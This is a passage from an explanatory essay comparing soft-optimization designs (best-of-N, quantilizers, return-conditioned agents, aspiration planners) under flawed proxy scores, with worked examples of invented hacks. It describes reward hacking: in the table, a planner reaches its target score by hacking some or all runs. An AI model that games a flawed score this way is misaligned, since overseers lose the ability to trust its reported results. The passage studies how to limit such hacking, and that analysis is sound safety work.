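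Khalaf and colleagues use the turning point to set the strength of selection. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of proxy and true scores to look for the setting with the highest average true quality. It can also tune a softer method, which generates N answers, multiplies each score by an adjustable factor, and picks an answer at random with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. Both methods still favour higher scores.

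A moderate target could do better than any choice of N when only the highest-scoring answers are bad. Suppose quality equals an answer's percentile, written as a fraction, up to the 99th percentile and is zero above it. The best choice of N is 9 or 10, with an average quality of 0.81, while an agent that picks an answer at the 95th percentile gets 0.95. But the operator has to know roughly where quality starts to fall, and if quality rises and falls several times as the score increases, the quality obtained with an exact target also rises and falls as the target is raised.

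Neither Yu and colleagues nor Laidlaw and colleagues tested this alternative. Their experiments, like Carey's with quantilizers, limited how hard an agent pursues a high score. Russo's bandit varies the level of the target, but it is a calculation about thresholds rather than a test of trained agents. The simulated clinic experiment described earlier comes closer to testing a moderate command, but it did not test whether the benefit score was flawed.

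### The same wrong score under three designs

To compare the designs directly using the invented hacks, suppose the operator wants an average score of 2. The return-conditioned agent receives a command for exactly 2, and the quantilizer keeps whatever top fraction averages 2. The planner has an aspiration of 2 and a correct model of how each plan affects the score, but no information that the score is flawed.

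| Agent | Runs with ten-point hack | Average true value | Runs with two-point hack | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-conditioned | almost none | 2.00 | 0.7% | 1.99 |
| Quantilizer | 1.3% | 1.87 | 1.1% | 1.98 |
| Planner, honest plans | none | 2.00 | none | 2.00 |
| Planner, hacks and average plans | 20% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The quantilizer keeps the top 7.5% of runs with the ten-point hack and the top 5.9% with the two-point hack. Because the quantilizer always keeps the highest-scoring runs, the return-conditioned agent is clearly safer against the ten-point hack. The two designs are almost equally safe against the two-point hack.

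The planner can meet its aspiration of 2 honestly or by hacking. With the ten-point hack, it can do work of average value and hack one run in five. With the two-point hack, it can hack every run and average exactly 2. The operator could rule out both strategies by also setting an aspiration of 2 for a second measure that neither hack affects, such as customers' confirmations.

The imitators do well here largely because the hacks are rare in the records, whereas the planner's behaviour depends on its selection rule.

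### A rougher goal with softer optimization

The essay on soft optimization is more hopeful. It argues that the operator doesn't have to specify the goal perfectly if the agent can accurately estimate how reliable its score is and limits its optimization to match. For example, the operator could show the agent good and bad ways of doing a task, with human ratings of the outcomes, and the agent would avoid plans too different from those examples to rate with confidence.

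The bound on a quantilizer's hidden cost also applies to error in the score. If the score is wrong by an average of ε in the base distribution, it is wrong by an average of at most ε/q in the top fraction q. With the ten-point hack in 0.1% of runs, ε is 0.01, and a q of about 0.8% gives the highest average true value, 2.4. If the hack occurs in 1% of runs, ε rises to 0.1, and the best q is about 5%, which gives an average of 1.7. An operator who kept q at 0.8% would then select only hacked runs and average 0.35. A larger q therefore makes the less accurate score usable, but the agent still achieves less than it could with the more accurate one.

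The essay also considers a different measure of reliability, based on how much probability the agent assigns to the true values of ordinary plans. Under this measure, the best policy is sometimes not a quantilizer, because it avoids the top of the range when the estimates there are too uncertain. Targeting a band of moderate scores similarly avoids the top. In the ten-point hack example, imitating runs that scored between 2 and 5 excludes almost every hack and gives an average true value of 2.4. With the two-point hack, about 2% of the runs in the band would still be hacked.

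A commenter replied that almost any way of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, so designers should ask which restraint fits the problem they have. A target band works against an error that appears only at the top of the score range, but not against padding that can produce any score.

The essay acknowledges that a bound on average error gives little information about situations absent from the training data. It also warns that a strict limit may be tempting to bypass. In the hack example, an operator who lowered q from 5% to 1% would see the average score rise and, without an audit, could easily mistake the extra hacks for better work.
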